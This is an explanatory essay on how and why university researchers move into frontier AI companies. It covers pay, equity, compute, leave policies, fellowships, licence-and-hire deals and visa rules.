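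A rough tally by The Atlantic found more than 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies, according to 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), a Chinese article on AI and the universities. The tally counts people working there at one point in time, not departures in a year, and some may have left their universities long ago. It also includes professors from outside computer science. Eighty people is a tiny fraction of American academics, but the companies' research teams were small to begin with, and a professor may bring students along.

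The pace seems to have picked up in 2026. 张, in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, summarises a report by The Information that names several of the year's recruits. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign went to Meta in July, and Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California joined Google DeepMind on academic leave in March. Joey Gonzalez, a computer science professor at Berkeley, said that departures had risen sharply that year and that he expected most colleagues on leave to stay in industry. Gonzalez is well placed to notice a rise, but he gave no figures, and the list of recruits doesn't show what share of academics left.

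### "100 times more likely"

In *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*, a 2026 essay in the journal Nature, Sanders and Schneier wrote that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. The copy on Schneier's website, titled *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, cites a 2025 paper by Jurowetzki, Hain, Wirtz and Bianchini for this figure.

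*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025) uses OpenAlex, an open catalogue of publications. It found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to move to industry, especially to the big technology firms, and that their work tended to become less novel and less influential afterwards.

The factor of 100 is the ratio of two probabilities that a statistical model predicts, not of rates counted in two actual groups. The two profiles differ in both career stage and citations, so the factor doesn't isolate the effect of being young. The ratio also doesn't show how large either probability is. One in 5,000 against one in 50 is a hundredfold difference, and so is one in 1,000 against one in ten. The "nearly seven million papers" behind the model don't settle this, because the probabilities depend on how many people with each profile actually moved.

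The sixfold difference that Akcigit and colleagues found between researchers under and over 40 does not contradict the other study's finding. A researcher ten years into a career may well be under 40, so both profiles could fall in the younger group. But the larger number may be too high because of how the two studies detect moves. A catalogue of papers normally reveals a move only when the researcher publishes from a company address. It will therefore include a star who joins a corporate laboratory and keeps publishing, but may miss an average researcher who takes a company job and never publishes again. Each such omission increases the ratio.

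The direction of the result is easier to believe than its size. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), a forerunner of the 2025 paper, found that researchers were much more likely to move if they used deep learning or wrote fewer papers with more impact. That fits the Census-linked study, in which academics who later joined industry had published less than those who were about to change universities.

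In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu followed 150,000 computer science researchers and found that papers at AI conferences predicted a move to a top technology firm more strongly than a move to academia. This is further evidence that visible success attracts companies, since any recruiter can look up an accepted paper. However, the talent behind the paper might have attracted offers anyway.

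## What do the companies offer that universities cannot?

A researcher with a strong record tends to have several offers, and the university's is seldom the largest. Besides a salary, the companies offer shares, access to chips and to models that few outsiders have used, engineers to help run experiments, years of research without applying for grants, and, in some cases, a mission. They usually combine these in one offer, so it is hard to tell which part persuaded a researcher to accept.

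### Pay

In 2016, its first full year, OpenAI had no shares to give, so it competed for researchers with cash. As a non-profit, it had to disclose what it paid its best-paid staff. Its tax filing for that year lists about $1.9 million for Sutskever and more than $800,000 for Ian Goodfellow, a researcher who joined in March. Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley professor on academic leave, received $425,000 although he started only in June.

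By 2025 companies were making offers of this size to people just out of training. Sternlicht reported that some new PhD graduates with no work experience were getting high six-figure or seven-figure offers. One student left the University of Chicago's doctoral programme for a "high six-figure" job at ByteDance. Larry Birnbaum, a computer science professor at Northwestern University, was trying to recruit a student whom Google had invited to its headquarters to talk to co-founder Sergey Brin and chief executive Sundar Pichai. Birnbaum said that corporate research jobs could pay up to five times a professor's average salary, or about $775,000 a year. These accounts may not be typical, because professors are likely to remember the most startling offers.

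That summer Meta set out to hire senior researchers from its rivals for a new group meant to build superintelligence. Altman said publicly that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A Meta executive told employees that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few leadership posts came with packages around that size. The best-known offer went to Matt Deitke, who was 24 and had left a doctorate at the University of Washington to co-found a start-up that trained AI agents to use computers. Sanders and Schneier cite a reported package of $250 million over four years.

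The package comes to $62.5 million a year. The top 1% of academic AI researchers in the United States earned more than $392,000 in 2021, measured in 2015 dollars. The package's annual pay is about 160 times that figure, or closer to 120 times after adjusting for inflation. A professor on the average salary would need about 1,600 years to earn the full amount.

Deitke's offer is a poor guide to what companies usually pay. Even in industry, the threshold for the top 1% of earners in 2021 was about a thirtieth of his yearly figure. His is also a single case, negotiated with a very rich company that was trying to catch up quickly.

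### Shares

The largest packages consist mostly of equity, which employees earn gradually, or "vest". Under a common four-year schedule, a quarter of the shares vest on the first anniversary and the rest in equal instalments. If the share price doesn't change, someone who receives $4 million of shares and resigns after 18 months keeps $1.5 million and forfeits the rest. A professor who returns to the university after one year of leave forfeits three-quarters of the grant, and one who gets a second year still forfeits half.

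Companies grant equity mainly as stock options or restricted stock units. A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, so it is worth the difference between that price and the market price. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share once the unit vests.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 showed how much equity awards can be worth. According to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026), employees held options to buy about 1.8 billion shares at an average price of $2.91. Investors in the offering paid $83. *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds about a billion restricted stock units to the options, values them all at $83 and divides the total among 5,300 employees, for an average of $43.9 million each.

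The typical employee has much less than that. The calculation leaves out tax and the cost of exercising the options, which is about $1 million per employee. Some of the awards probably have yet to vest, and some may belong to people who have left. The earliest staff's large holdings also raise the average. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees have more than $10 million and 600 have more than $100 million. Since 2,800 is just over half the staff, the median employee would have roughly $10 million, which is still more than most professors earn in a lifetime.

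Before Anthropic's listing, staff could sell their stock only in private deals. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* mentions that some had done so. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and may sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. The remaining restrictions lift in stages over the following year.

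Until then, staff bear the risk that the share price will fall. The shares opened at $111.50, closed the first day at $97.17 and ended the next at $88.30, according to Cameron and to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Ten days later they were back at about $105. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* presents Cerebras, an AI chip company, as a warning. Its shares had fallen sharply in the six months since its listing, and employees who held on to them lost out.

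Once employees can sell their shares, only the unvested ones give them a financial reason to stay. Many will be able to afford to retire, teach, or resign over a decision they think is dangerous, but it is too early to know how many will do so.

The listing also makes the equity offered to recruits easier to value. A grant of $1 million in listed shares is worth about $1 million, so a recruit can compare it with a salary without guessing. But the chance of a huge gain has shrunk. An option at $2.91 had gained more than 28-fold in price by the offering. For a share granted at $105 to rise as much, Anthropic would have to be worth about $40 trillion. Someone who wants that sort of return would do better to join a start-up and accept the much larger chance of ending up with nothing.

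Anthropic's staff cost it more than $100,000 per person per month, according to Hale (2026) in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. That figure probably includes equity as well as salary.

### Chips, unreleased models and engineers

Even if a university matched a company's pay, it could not offer a researcher as much computing power. In 2025 Britain opened Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer at the University of Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips. The government paid £225 million (about $300 million) for it. Alphabet, Google's parent company, projected capital spending of $175–185 billion for 2026 (Li, Zheng et al., 2026, *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*). At that rate, it spends the price of Isambard-AI every 15 hours. Alphabet's budget also covers data centres for its search engine and cloud business, but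 if only a tenth went to AI research, the company would still spend that much on research in less than a week.

Companies can offer researchers far more computing power than universities can. Isambard, a supercomputer shared by researchers across Britain, would take seven months to reach California's compute threshold for a frontier model, even if one researcher had the whole machine and each chip ran continuously at a thousand trillion operations a second. Anthropic had commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of compute, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

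Few universities try to build models that compete at the frontier. 爱范儿 reports that academic laboratories independently built about 65% of large machine-learning models in the early 2010s and less than 10% in the 2020s. Universities can still train a respectable model on public computers. Sanders and Schneier cite Apertus, a language model that two Swiss universities built with the national supercomputing centre and released along with its data and development process, but its makers did not design it to compete at the frontier.

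Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, went to Google DeepMind to lead its work on AI safety and alignment. According to 爱范儿, she explained the move partly by saying that she needed the data, compute and budget that frontier safety research requires. Her reasons make sense for her subject, because anyone who wants to change how a frontier model learns to behave has to work where one is being trained, and no university trains one. She did not list pay, but people seldom do when explaining a new job in public, so we can infer little from the omission.

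Companies also have models that outsiders cannot use. When Anthropic limited access to Mythos, its model with the strongest hacking abilities, most academics could not study it. Records of how people use the models are just as hard to get. Because OpenAI has the conversations, it can report that about 1.3 million people a week use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics. It also planned to give 100,000 university researchers free access to its frontier models, which would help researchers who want to use a model as a tool more than those who want to study how training shaped it or test the next one before release.

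Engineers may matter nearly as much as chips. A professor's experiments depend largely on doctoral students, who are still learning and will leave when they graduate. A company researcher, by contrast, can draw on an engineering organisation of hundreds, according to 爱范儿.

### No more grant applications

A university researcher with an idea that is expensive to test may have to win a grant, buy equipment, hire engineers and wait for time on a shared computer before testing it. At a company, the chips and staff are often already there. A mid-career professor could value this more than a higher salary.

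This freedom depends on the company continuing to want the work. John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for leading AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. By July 2026 the company had reassigned most of the original AlphaFold paper's authors within a year, according to 爱范儿's summary of a Financial Times report. Nearly a quarter of the full-time core authors had left Google. Jumper himself spent time on an AI coding team. Pushmeet Kohli, who runs Google's AI-for-science research, replied that the science team had widened its work but not changed direction.

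Applying for a grant is tedious, but a successful application gives a professor a few years in which nobody can easily make them drop a research question, even if it falls out of fashion.

### A mission, and an interview about it

Anthropic tells applicants that everyone there came for its mission, and it tries to check this by giving every candidate a "culture interview". One candidate told Mills (2026), writing in *Scoop*, that they were asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Other applicants remembered a more general question about safety and revenue. The company also does not negotiate pay, so candidates cannot use rival offers to raise it.

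According to a source of Mills's, Dario Amodei has wondered whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. Interviews may not reveal this, because applicants who know what they will be asked can work out what to say. Mills notes that some pay thousands of dollars for coaching and mock interviews. One applicant wrote on an anonymous forum that they had admitted to the interviewer they would be unhappy if the share price fell to zero, and thought the answer had gone down badly. A company that asks about this will turn away some candid applicants as well as some who want only money.

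In a blog post quoted in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026), Amodei also made the broader claim that many of the thousands of people Anthropic had recruited joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and says that after about five such messages a rival gets sick of it and soon has a team doing the same thing. Amodei has heard more recruits explain their choice than any outsider has, but he heard them as their future boss. He gave no count of how many named a safety practice or would have joined without one.

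### Rivals bid for the same three people

Three well-known researchers changed employers within about a month in 2026. All three already worked outside academia, so their moves help show what attracts researchers whom any frontier company would pay well.

Noam Shazeer left graduate study at Berkeley for Google in 2000 and later co-wrote the transformer paper. He resigned in 2021 after Google declined to release a chatbot he had helped develop, and co-founded Character.AI. In 2024 Google brought him back through a deal that also licensed his start-up's technology and was worth about $2.7 billion, according to 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026). Google made him a leader of Gemini, its main family of models. In June 2026, less than two years later, he left for OpenAI to lead its research on model architecture.

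Shazeer said in his announcement that the decision to move had been difficult and that he looked forward to working with OpenAI's team (Moyo, 2026, *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*). Altman replied that he had wanted to work with Shazeer since OpenAI began: "Only took 10 years." A commentary on a Chinese business site, *谷歌Transformer之父跳槽OpenAI，沙泽尔究竟在想什么？* (虎嗅网, 2026), gives fuller reasons. It says that product reviews at Google involved several departments and took months, and that Google had deleted some of Shazeer's internal posts and restricted his speech. These reasons fit his first departure from Google, but Shazeer did not give them for his second.

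Jumper announced in the same week that he was leaving for Anthropic, after nearly nine years at DeepMind (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). A month earlier, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's first recruits, had joined Anthropic to work on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text.

Google had plenty of chips and money, so a lack of resources cannot easily explain why it lost two of these people. 钛媒体 attributes the losses to a conflict between Google's advertising business and its AI ambitions. Equity is another possible explanation. OpenAI had confidentially filed to list its shares when Shazeer joined, and Anthropic listed five months after hiring Jumper. Shares in either company had more room to multiply in value than shares in Alphabet, which was already among the world's most valuable companies. The moves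 alone do not show whether the researchers were drawn by the mission or by the prospect of a listing.

### What people say and what they choose

Surveys avoid some of this difficulty, because respondents have no new employer to please. In a survey of more than 400 AI researchers published in 2023 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, respondents more often cited a lack of skilled people than a lack of compute as the main constraint on their work. This suggests that not every academic urgently needs more compute. But most AI research does not involve training a frontier model, and the survey took place before ChatGPT made the largest models the main focus of the field.

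Researchers will accept lower pay for the freedom to publish. Sanders and Schneier cite studies in which industry research jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries about 20% lower than similar jobs that forbid it. On a salary of $200,000, that difference is $40,000, but a frontier company can offer several times that to make up for restrictions on publishing.

Refusals ought to be the best evidence, since they mean giving up money. Every academic Sternlicht interviewed was committed to staying, but they were all still professors, and she did not report how large their offers had been. Anasse Bari, a computer scientist at New York University, told her that he had received many offers from industry and put his university commitments first. He wants to explore designs that the companies neglect, including a model based on the intelligence of birds. Luís Amaral of Northwestern is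 staying for ethical reasons: he thinks the companies have oversold their models and will do great harm.

The researchers reported to have refused the largest offers later joined Meta. Deitke turned down about $125 million from the company, according to the New York Times, and accepted after Meta doubled it. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, had declined a Meta package that might have reached $1.5 billion over six years. Meta disputed the description. Tulloch joined Meta that October, and neither side published the terms. His start-up was already worth billions, so refusing Meta had not meant settling for a modest salary.

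What matters most to recruits probably depends on their current position. For the young researchers who make up most of the departures from universities, pay is the simplest explanation, since a typical move raised earnings by more than half. Tenured professors already live comfortably, and Dragan's reasons suggest that the chance to do research they couldn't otherwise do can matter more to them. The rise after 2017 in moves to large, established firms, which had the most data and compute, also supports this. Researchers choosing between two frontier companies can expect high pay and plenty of chips at both, so their colleagues, the prospects for the shares, and trust in the leadership can matter more. The evidence is weakest for professors, because it consists mainly of what a few of them have said.

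### Is one researcher worth $62.5 million a year?

Sanders and Schneier think companies are wrong to spend so much on individuals. They trace the practice to the legend of the "10x engineer", who supposedly achieves ten times as much as a colleague. They argue that research is a team effort, and cite a study of papers published between 1900 and 2011, in which work by larger collaborations consistently had more impact, and another that found Nobel laureates publishing with larger and larger teams. They also argue that good institutions make everyone in them more productive and outlast any one member. They therefore think universities should raise the pay of doctoral students and postdocs and limit salary growth for famous professors.

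Star researchers may still be worth their high pay, because even when large teams produce the best papers, they can depend on one or two members to choose the right problem. A commenter on Schneier's website compared this to football, saying that clubs pay Cristiano Ronaldo well because he improves the whole team.

The companies' spending on equipment strengthens the argument. By Sanders and Schneier's own figures, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent $380 billion on AI in 2025, an average of $95 billion each. Deitke's $62.5 million a year is less than a tenth of 1% of that average. If one person's ideas made the spending even 0.1% more productive, the gain would exceed Deitke's pay. The same ideas would save a university almost nothing, because it has so little compute. A researcher's judgement is therefore worth more to an employer with more chips, which is a large part of why universities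 cannot match the offers.

There is some evidence that hiring AI workers benefits companies financially. Li and colleagues used employment records to map moves between firms from 2010 to 2022. They gave each firm a score that rises when it recruits AI workers from other well-connected firms. An increase of one standard deviation in the score was associated with a company value about 2.3% higher the next year, after they accounted for workforce size and assets. But company value is what investors think a firm is worth, and investors may simply be impressed by the hires. The study also counts AI workers of every kind, so it supports hiring good people widely at least as much as paying one person a very large sum.

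Sanders and Schneier's faith in institutions is also open to question. They cite Google DeepMind as an example of a strong institution because of AlphaFold, but within months of their essay most of the AlphaFold paper's authors had moved to other work or left.

Even a company that calculates correctly may be paying to weaken a competitor. Zaremba suspected this of the companies that bid for him in 2015, and another commenter on Schneier's essay sees the same motive in the recent deals. Investors back a start-up because of its people, the commenter argues, so a large company that hires them also cuts off its competitor's funding. Such a bid can be profitable without producing better science.

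## By what routes do academics move into the companies?

Jelani Nelson, who designs algorithms that summarise huge streams of data, chaired Berkeley's computer science department until he moved to Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic could judge him by years of published papers, but a company knows much less about someone just finishing a doctorate. Junior researchers therefore often start with an internship or fellowship, which lets the company watch them work before offering them a job. An established professor usually receives a job offer without this step, and then has to decide how much of the university post to keep.

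### From first contact to contract

A direct approach often begins with a message from someone the professor knows, such as a former student who now works at the company. The professor visits, meets possible colleagues and perhaps gives a talk. If both sides are still interested, the company makes an offer that sets the salary, equity, role and start date. The professor can then ask the dean for leave or a part-time post, knowing what they stand to lose if the dean refuses.

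Public announcements often omit these terms. When the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo joined Meta, it was unclear whether he would keep teaching at Stanford or take full leave. 张's summary of The Information's list of 2026 moves also includes the computer scientists Bo Li and Rahul Jain and the physicist Maissam Barkeshli, who joined Anthropic in July.

Some of these moves were probably connected. Koyejo and Li had co-founded Virtue AI, an AI security start-up, with Dawn Song of Berkeley and Carlos Guestrin of Stanford. Song joined Meta in late June, and Koyejo and Li followed in July. Meta hired a professor from each of three universities within about five weeks, possibly through a single negotiation.

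By the end of July, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University was joking that "I'm joining Anthropic" had become an academic meme, according to 爱范儿.

### What the leave rules allow

A professor who wants to try a company job without giving up tenure normally needs unpaid leave, during which they can take a company salary. A sabbatical, the paid research break that universities typically offer after six years of service, is usually unsuitable. UC Santa Cruz's *Campus Academic Personnel Manual*, for example, forbids professors to take other employment during a sabbatical, with narrow exceptions.

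Universities limit these leaves in different ways. The table draws on the University of California's rules, MIT's *Leaves of Absence and Faculty Teaching Relief*, Harvard Medical School's *Leaves of Absence*, and Stanford School of Medicine's *Leave Policies*, which quotes the university-wide rules.

| Institution | Longest continuous leave | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| University of California | One year, renewable by up to a year at a time "but not indefinitely" | Normally only tenured professors, or those with equivalent security, get more than a year |
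| MIT | One year, plus a second if the dean agrees; longer only in extraordinary circumstances | For untenured professors, the leave normally counts towards the tenure deadline |
| Stanford School of Medicine | Two academic years, for professors on nine-month contracts | Normally no more than six quarters of leave of any kind in seven years |
| Harvard Medical School | Two years | No more than one request every seventh year |

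Stanford's leave allowance for professors is six quarters, or two academic years, and a professor who spends all of it at a company normally has to wait years for another leave. Sabbaticals count toward the allowance, so someone who took a full-year sabbatical three years ago would have only one year left to spend at a company.

If a Harvard Medical School professor has not returned after two years away, the appointment ends automatically, even if it was tenured. Harvard Chan School, the university's school of public health, also ends the appointment after two years.

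A professor who resigns may be able to return. Under UW-Madison's *Leave of Absence Policy*, a tenured professor who resigned can come back within two years without a new tenure review if there is a vacancy, the department supports the request and the dean approves it. A professor on leave from Harvard Medical School is guaranteed the post for as long as the leave lasts.

The rules also restrict the purpose of the leave. MIT grants professional leave for professional development or public service. The University of California requires work for an outside organisation to improve what the professor can contribute after returning. Its non-exhaustive list of good reasons includes entrepreneurship and work for non-profits, but not an ordinary job at a large company. UCSF's *FAQs for HSCP members Leaves of Absence Without Pay*, written for health-science staff at the university's San Francisco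 campus, states that leave for entrepreneurship is not meant as a trial period for someone thinking of moving to industry.

Professors also have to make arrangements for their students. UW-Madison expects the professor and the department to agree on a plan, which may mean transferring some students to other supervisors. Harvard University's *Guidelines for Managing Faculty Research Portfolio During Leave of Absence* (2024) recommends that the professor and the school sign a memorandum setting out the professor's duties while away and any limits on them. A professor who keeps supervising students while at a company needs such an agreement, because a meeting about a student's unpublished work could easily touch on the company's research.

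### Nelson's options

Under the University of California's rules, Nelson could resign or ask for unpaid leave. A leave request would go to Berkeley's chancellor, who would have to consider how the absence would affect the department's teaching, research and administration. The department's chair would normally be well placed to judge this, but Nelson was the chair.

The first leave would generally have to end by 30 June, the end of the academic year, so a professor who started at a company in March would need a renewal after about four months. Berkeley could hire someone to cover Nelson's work, but only for the length of the leave.

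Leave can also suit the university, because a professor may resign if the dean refuses it. Granting leave costs nothing in salary and preserves some chance that the professor will return, but the department has to keep the permanent post open during the leave.

The company's ordinary vesting schedule discourages researchers from returning to academia. Someone who goes back after two years forfeits half of a four-year equity grant. For a $4 million grant, that half is worth about 13 years of an average professor's salary.

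### Will the professors on leave return?

Joey Gonzalez, the Berkeley computer scientist who expects most colleagues on leave to stay in industry, worries about a cycle that used to benefit both sides. Ideally, in his view, professors go to a company, learn how it works and bring that knowledge back to the classroom. But according to 张, he told The Information that if he had industry's research resources, he would find it very hard to go back to working with graduate students who had very limited equipment.

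Some professors have taken leave to work at a company and then returned to their universities. Akcigit and colleagues mention Fei-Fei Li, who took leave from Stanford in 2017 to lead AI at Google's cloud business and returned the next year. Pieter Abbeel spent part of 2016 on leave at OpenAI and then went back to Berkeley. Both returned before the largest models needed computing clusters that no university could afford, so they gave up less than a professor returning today would.

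The five-year figures for academics who move to industry combine professors on leave with new graduates, so the 2026 leaves will be a better test of Gonzalez's prediction. At universities that limit leave to two years, professors who left this year will have to return or resign by about 2028, and anyone with a list of their names could then check which they did.

Academics outside computer science have also begun taking leave to join the companies. OpenAI appointed Aaron Chatterji, a Duke University professor, as its chief economist in October 2024, and he was still on leave from Duke in July 2026, according to Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*. At Stanford's business school, Andrew Hall and Chad Jones are on leave this academic year. The school's dean, Sarah Soule, has said she worries about losing faculty to the frontier laboratories, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB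 dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026).

### Keeping both jobs

Academics can avoid the deadline by holding a joint appointment. Yann LeCun kept a part-time post at New York University while he worked at Meta. Sternlicht says that before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and FAIR (Meta's fundamental research laboratory) let established academics keep at least part of their university jobs.

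Professors disagree about whether hybrid appointments are becoming rarer. Anasse Bari of New York University told Sternlicht that they are, because companies now offer millions of dollars for a full-time commitment. Others told her that nothing had changed. In the same year, several academics told The Information that hybrid appointments were increasingly common, in an article that Michael Parekh quotes in his newsletter.

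These accounts may not all concern the same people. The Information's article mentions hybrid appointments straight after describing a Meta programme for doctoral students, while Bari was talking about established professors. Companies could be sharing more students with universities while asking senior researchers to work for them full-time.

The payroll data are inconclusive. They show a slight rise in second jobs outside academia, but they cover jobs of every kind and end in 2021, before the bidding for researchers became so intense.

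Universities can also refuse. Stefano Ermon, a computer scientist at Stanford, told The Information that Stanford dislikes such arrangements and wants people "100% committed to academia". That may help explain why Li took leave to work at Google and then returned, instead of splitting her week between Google and Stanford.

### Doctorates and internships inside a company

Meta has offered some students in London, Paris and Tel Aviv a place at FAIR while they study for a doctorate at a local university. Hugo Touvron and Gautier Izacard, who co-wrote the paper on Llama, Meta's first widely used large language model, trained this way. In France, a national scheme called CIFRE supports such doctorates. The company employs the student for three years, a university laboratory supervises the research, and the state pays the company a subsidy.

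A company that employs a doctoral student pays a salary, provides access to its chips, and has several years to decide whether to offer a permanent job. The student risks the company losing interest in the subject halfway through the thesis. A university supervisor can then help the student finish, but cannot replace the company's computing cluster.

An internship is a smaller commitment and usually lasts a few months. MIT GSU's *Article 24. Leaves of Absence*, part of the graduate workers' contract at MIT, allows unpaid leave for a full-time internship if both the student's research supervisor and academic adviser approve. A professor can therefore stop a student from going, although the student may respond by leaving for good.

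An internship gives the company no hold over the student afterwards. Wojciech Zaremba had interned at Facebook before he joined OpenAI's founding team.

### Fellowships and residencies

Fellowships and residencies are for people who have some research or engineering ability but have not worked at an AI company. They usually last longer than a summer internship, and many take people who have already graduated or come from other fields.

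Applicants to Anthropic's four-month safety fellowship provide references, take technical tests, and have interviews and a research discussion. Anthropic has said more than 40% of the fellowship's first cohort later joined the company full-time.

That is a high rate for a programme that doesn't promise anyone a job, but it doesn't show how much the fellowship helped. Anthropic picked the fellows from a large pool of applicants, and some of them might have got a job there anyway. The company also had four months to watch each fellow choose experiments, deal with failed ones and write up the results, which it could not do in a day of interviews.

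OpenAI's residency lasts six months and is meant for researchers and engineers from other fields, such as physics or neuroscience. Residents work on OpenAI's teams, and the company has paid them at a rate of about $210,000 a year. It treats the residency as a route to a permanent job. An Anthropic fellow who doesn't get a job offer at the end can still leave with a published paper.

Google DeepMind takes enrolled university students through Google's student researcher programme. They join a research project under a Google scientist for several months and then return to their degrees, so the programme suits doctoral students who want to finish their doctorate.

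Several companies also recruit from MATS (ML Alignment and Theory Scholars), an independent programme that trains people in AI safety research. Its mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, and non-profit and government groups. Candidates apply to work with particular mentors, who set their own tests and choose whom to take. The summer 2026 programme lasted 12 weeks and provided a $15,000 stipend and a separate budget for compute. The stipend works out at $1,250 a week, about a third of the $3,850 a week that Anthropic pays its fellows. Some participants continue their projects for another six months or more.

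MATS has reported that about 80% of its earlier participants work in AI safety. That figure includes people at non-profits and government institutes, so the share hired by frontier companies must be lower. Hiring from MATS appeals to a company because one of its own researchers may already have supervised the candidate for three months while MATS paid the stipend.

### Selling or licensing a start-up

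A professor can also join a frontier company by selling it a start-up they founded, as Geoffrey Hinton did when Google bought DNNresearch. If the start-up's technology came from university research, the university may own the patents, and without a licence the founders would have little to sell. The buyer acquires the whole company, including its contracts and debts, and competition authorities may have to review a large purchase before it goes ahead.

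In a licence-and-hire deal, a larger company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its leading staff without buying the start-up. Sanders and Schneier call such deals "reverse-acquihires" and say technology firms are spending billions on them.

Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI in March 2024 shows how the money can be divided. Inflection had built a chatbot called Pi and had about 70 staff. Microsoft hired most of them, including Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two of the three founders, and reportedly paid the start-up about $650 million:

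- About $620 million was for a licence to use Inflection's models. The licence was non-exclusive, so Inflection could still use the models and license them to others.
- About $30 million was for Inflection's agreement not to sue over the hiring.

The people who moved signed separate employment contracts with Microsoft. Inflection used the licence money to repay its investors, who reportedly got back between 1.1 and 1.5 times what they had put in. It appointed a new chief executive and turned to selling AI to businesses.

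The licence fee gave the investors a reason to accept a deal that left them owning a company without most of its staff. The fee was probably worth more to them than the licence was to Microsoft, which already had access to OpenAI's models. Britain's competition authority decided that hiring the team and licensing its technology together amounted to a merger it could review. It cleared the deal in September 2024. The structure may save time, but a company can't count on it to avoid a review.

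Abbeel used this route after he returned from leave at OpenAI. He co-founded Covariant, which made AI for warehouse robots, with two of his former students, Peter Chen and Rocky Duan, and another colleague. In August 2024 Amazon hired Abbeel, Chen, Duan and about a quarter of Covariant's staff, and took a non-exclusive licence to its models. Amazon later put Abbeel in charge of research on its frontier models.

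### Non-competes and notice

A non-compete clause forbids an employee to work for a rival for some time after leaving. California, where many frontier AI researchers work, has refused to enforce almost all such clauses since the nineteenth century, so an employee there can usually resign from one company and start at another the next day. The employee must still protect the former company's trade secrets. In 2025 xAI sued a former engineer whom it accused of taking confidential files before accepting a job at OpenAI.

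British courts will enforce a reasonable non-compete, and British contracts often include garden leave, during which a departing employee stays on the payroll but does no work. John Jumper reportedly has a year of garden leave between Google DeepMind and Anthropic. If so, he could not start until about June 2027, by which time much of what he knows about Google's unreleased models would be out of date.

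Professors seldom have non-compete clauses, so the teaching calendar causes most of the delays in their moves. The American Association of University Professors asks those who resign to give notice by 15 May, or within 30 days of receiving the next year's terms if that is later, but it cannot enforce this. Leaving in the middle of a semester may damage a professor's relations with colleagues, which matters more to someone who hopes to come back.

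### Visas

American visa rules make it easier for universities than for companies to hire foreigners. Companies are limited to a total of 85,000 new H-1Bs a year, the usual visa for skilled workers, and applicants enter a lottery when demand is higher. Universities are exempt from the limit. A foreign scientist who has worked at a university for years without entering the lottery may therefore have to enter it to join a company.

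With a joint appointment, someone who keeps an exempt university job can add a company job without going through the lottery, but only while the university job continues. Full-time unpaid leave is riskier because the exemption depends on actually working for the university.

The O-1 visa, for people of extraordinary ability, has no annual limit. An applicant without a major international award must meet at least three of eight criteria, which include scholarly publications, judging other people's work and high pay. Many successful academics have published and reviewed papers, and a frontier company's offer may satisfy the pay criterion by itself.

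Recent changes to the H-1B visa have favoured employers that pay well. Since 2026 the lottery has given better-paid jobs more entries, up to four each. In September 2025 the US government also imposed a $100,000 charge, initially for one year, on new petitions for workers outside the country. Anthropic was already spending more than that per employee each month. For a university hiring a postdoc from abroad, the charge could exceed a year's salary.

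Visa rules constrain students and recent graduates more than famous professors, many of whom have had permanent residence for years. Foreign graduates in technical fields have usually been able to work for up to three years on an extension of their student status, which gives a company several chances to enter them in the H-1B visa lottery. Short programmes offer less help with visas. Anthropic, for example, does not sponsor visas for its fellowship and requires fellows to have permission already to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. A graduate in Delhi may therefore find it legally easier to take a permanent job at Anthropic than to join the four-month fellowship, though much harder to get the job.

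## Why do the companies hire economists, philosophers and mathematicians?

Most of the academics who join frontier companies were already working on AI. The companies also recruit economists, philosophers, mathematicians and physicists, and it is less obvious why a company that trains models would want them. It might need their skills, or it might want the trust that governments and the public place in professors. The academics may want access to private data and a larger audience. More than one of these reasons can apply to the same person, and the work recruits do gives some idea of which matters most.

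### What the economists can see

Technology companies employed economists long before ChatGPT. Athey and Luca (2019), in *Economists (and Economics) in Tech Companies*, describe hundreds of people with economics doctorates joining the sector within five years to work on problems such as pricing and platform design. Employers can see the value of this work because a better pricing rule brings in more money.

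The frontier companies want economists mainly to study how AI affects the economy. OpenAI (2024) asked Aaron Chatterji, its chief economist, to research AI's economic effects and ways to spread its benefits. In January 2026 Google DeepMind advertised for a "Chief AGI Economist". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The job description, reported in Business Today's *Google DeepMind to study how economies function after AGI* (2026), covered "the future of scarcity and the distribution of power and resources". Alexander Imas, a University of Chicago economist, is now DeepMind's Director of AGI Economics. He discussed how governments might tax and redistribute wealth from AI in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

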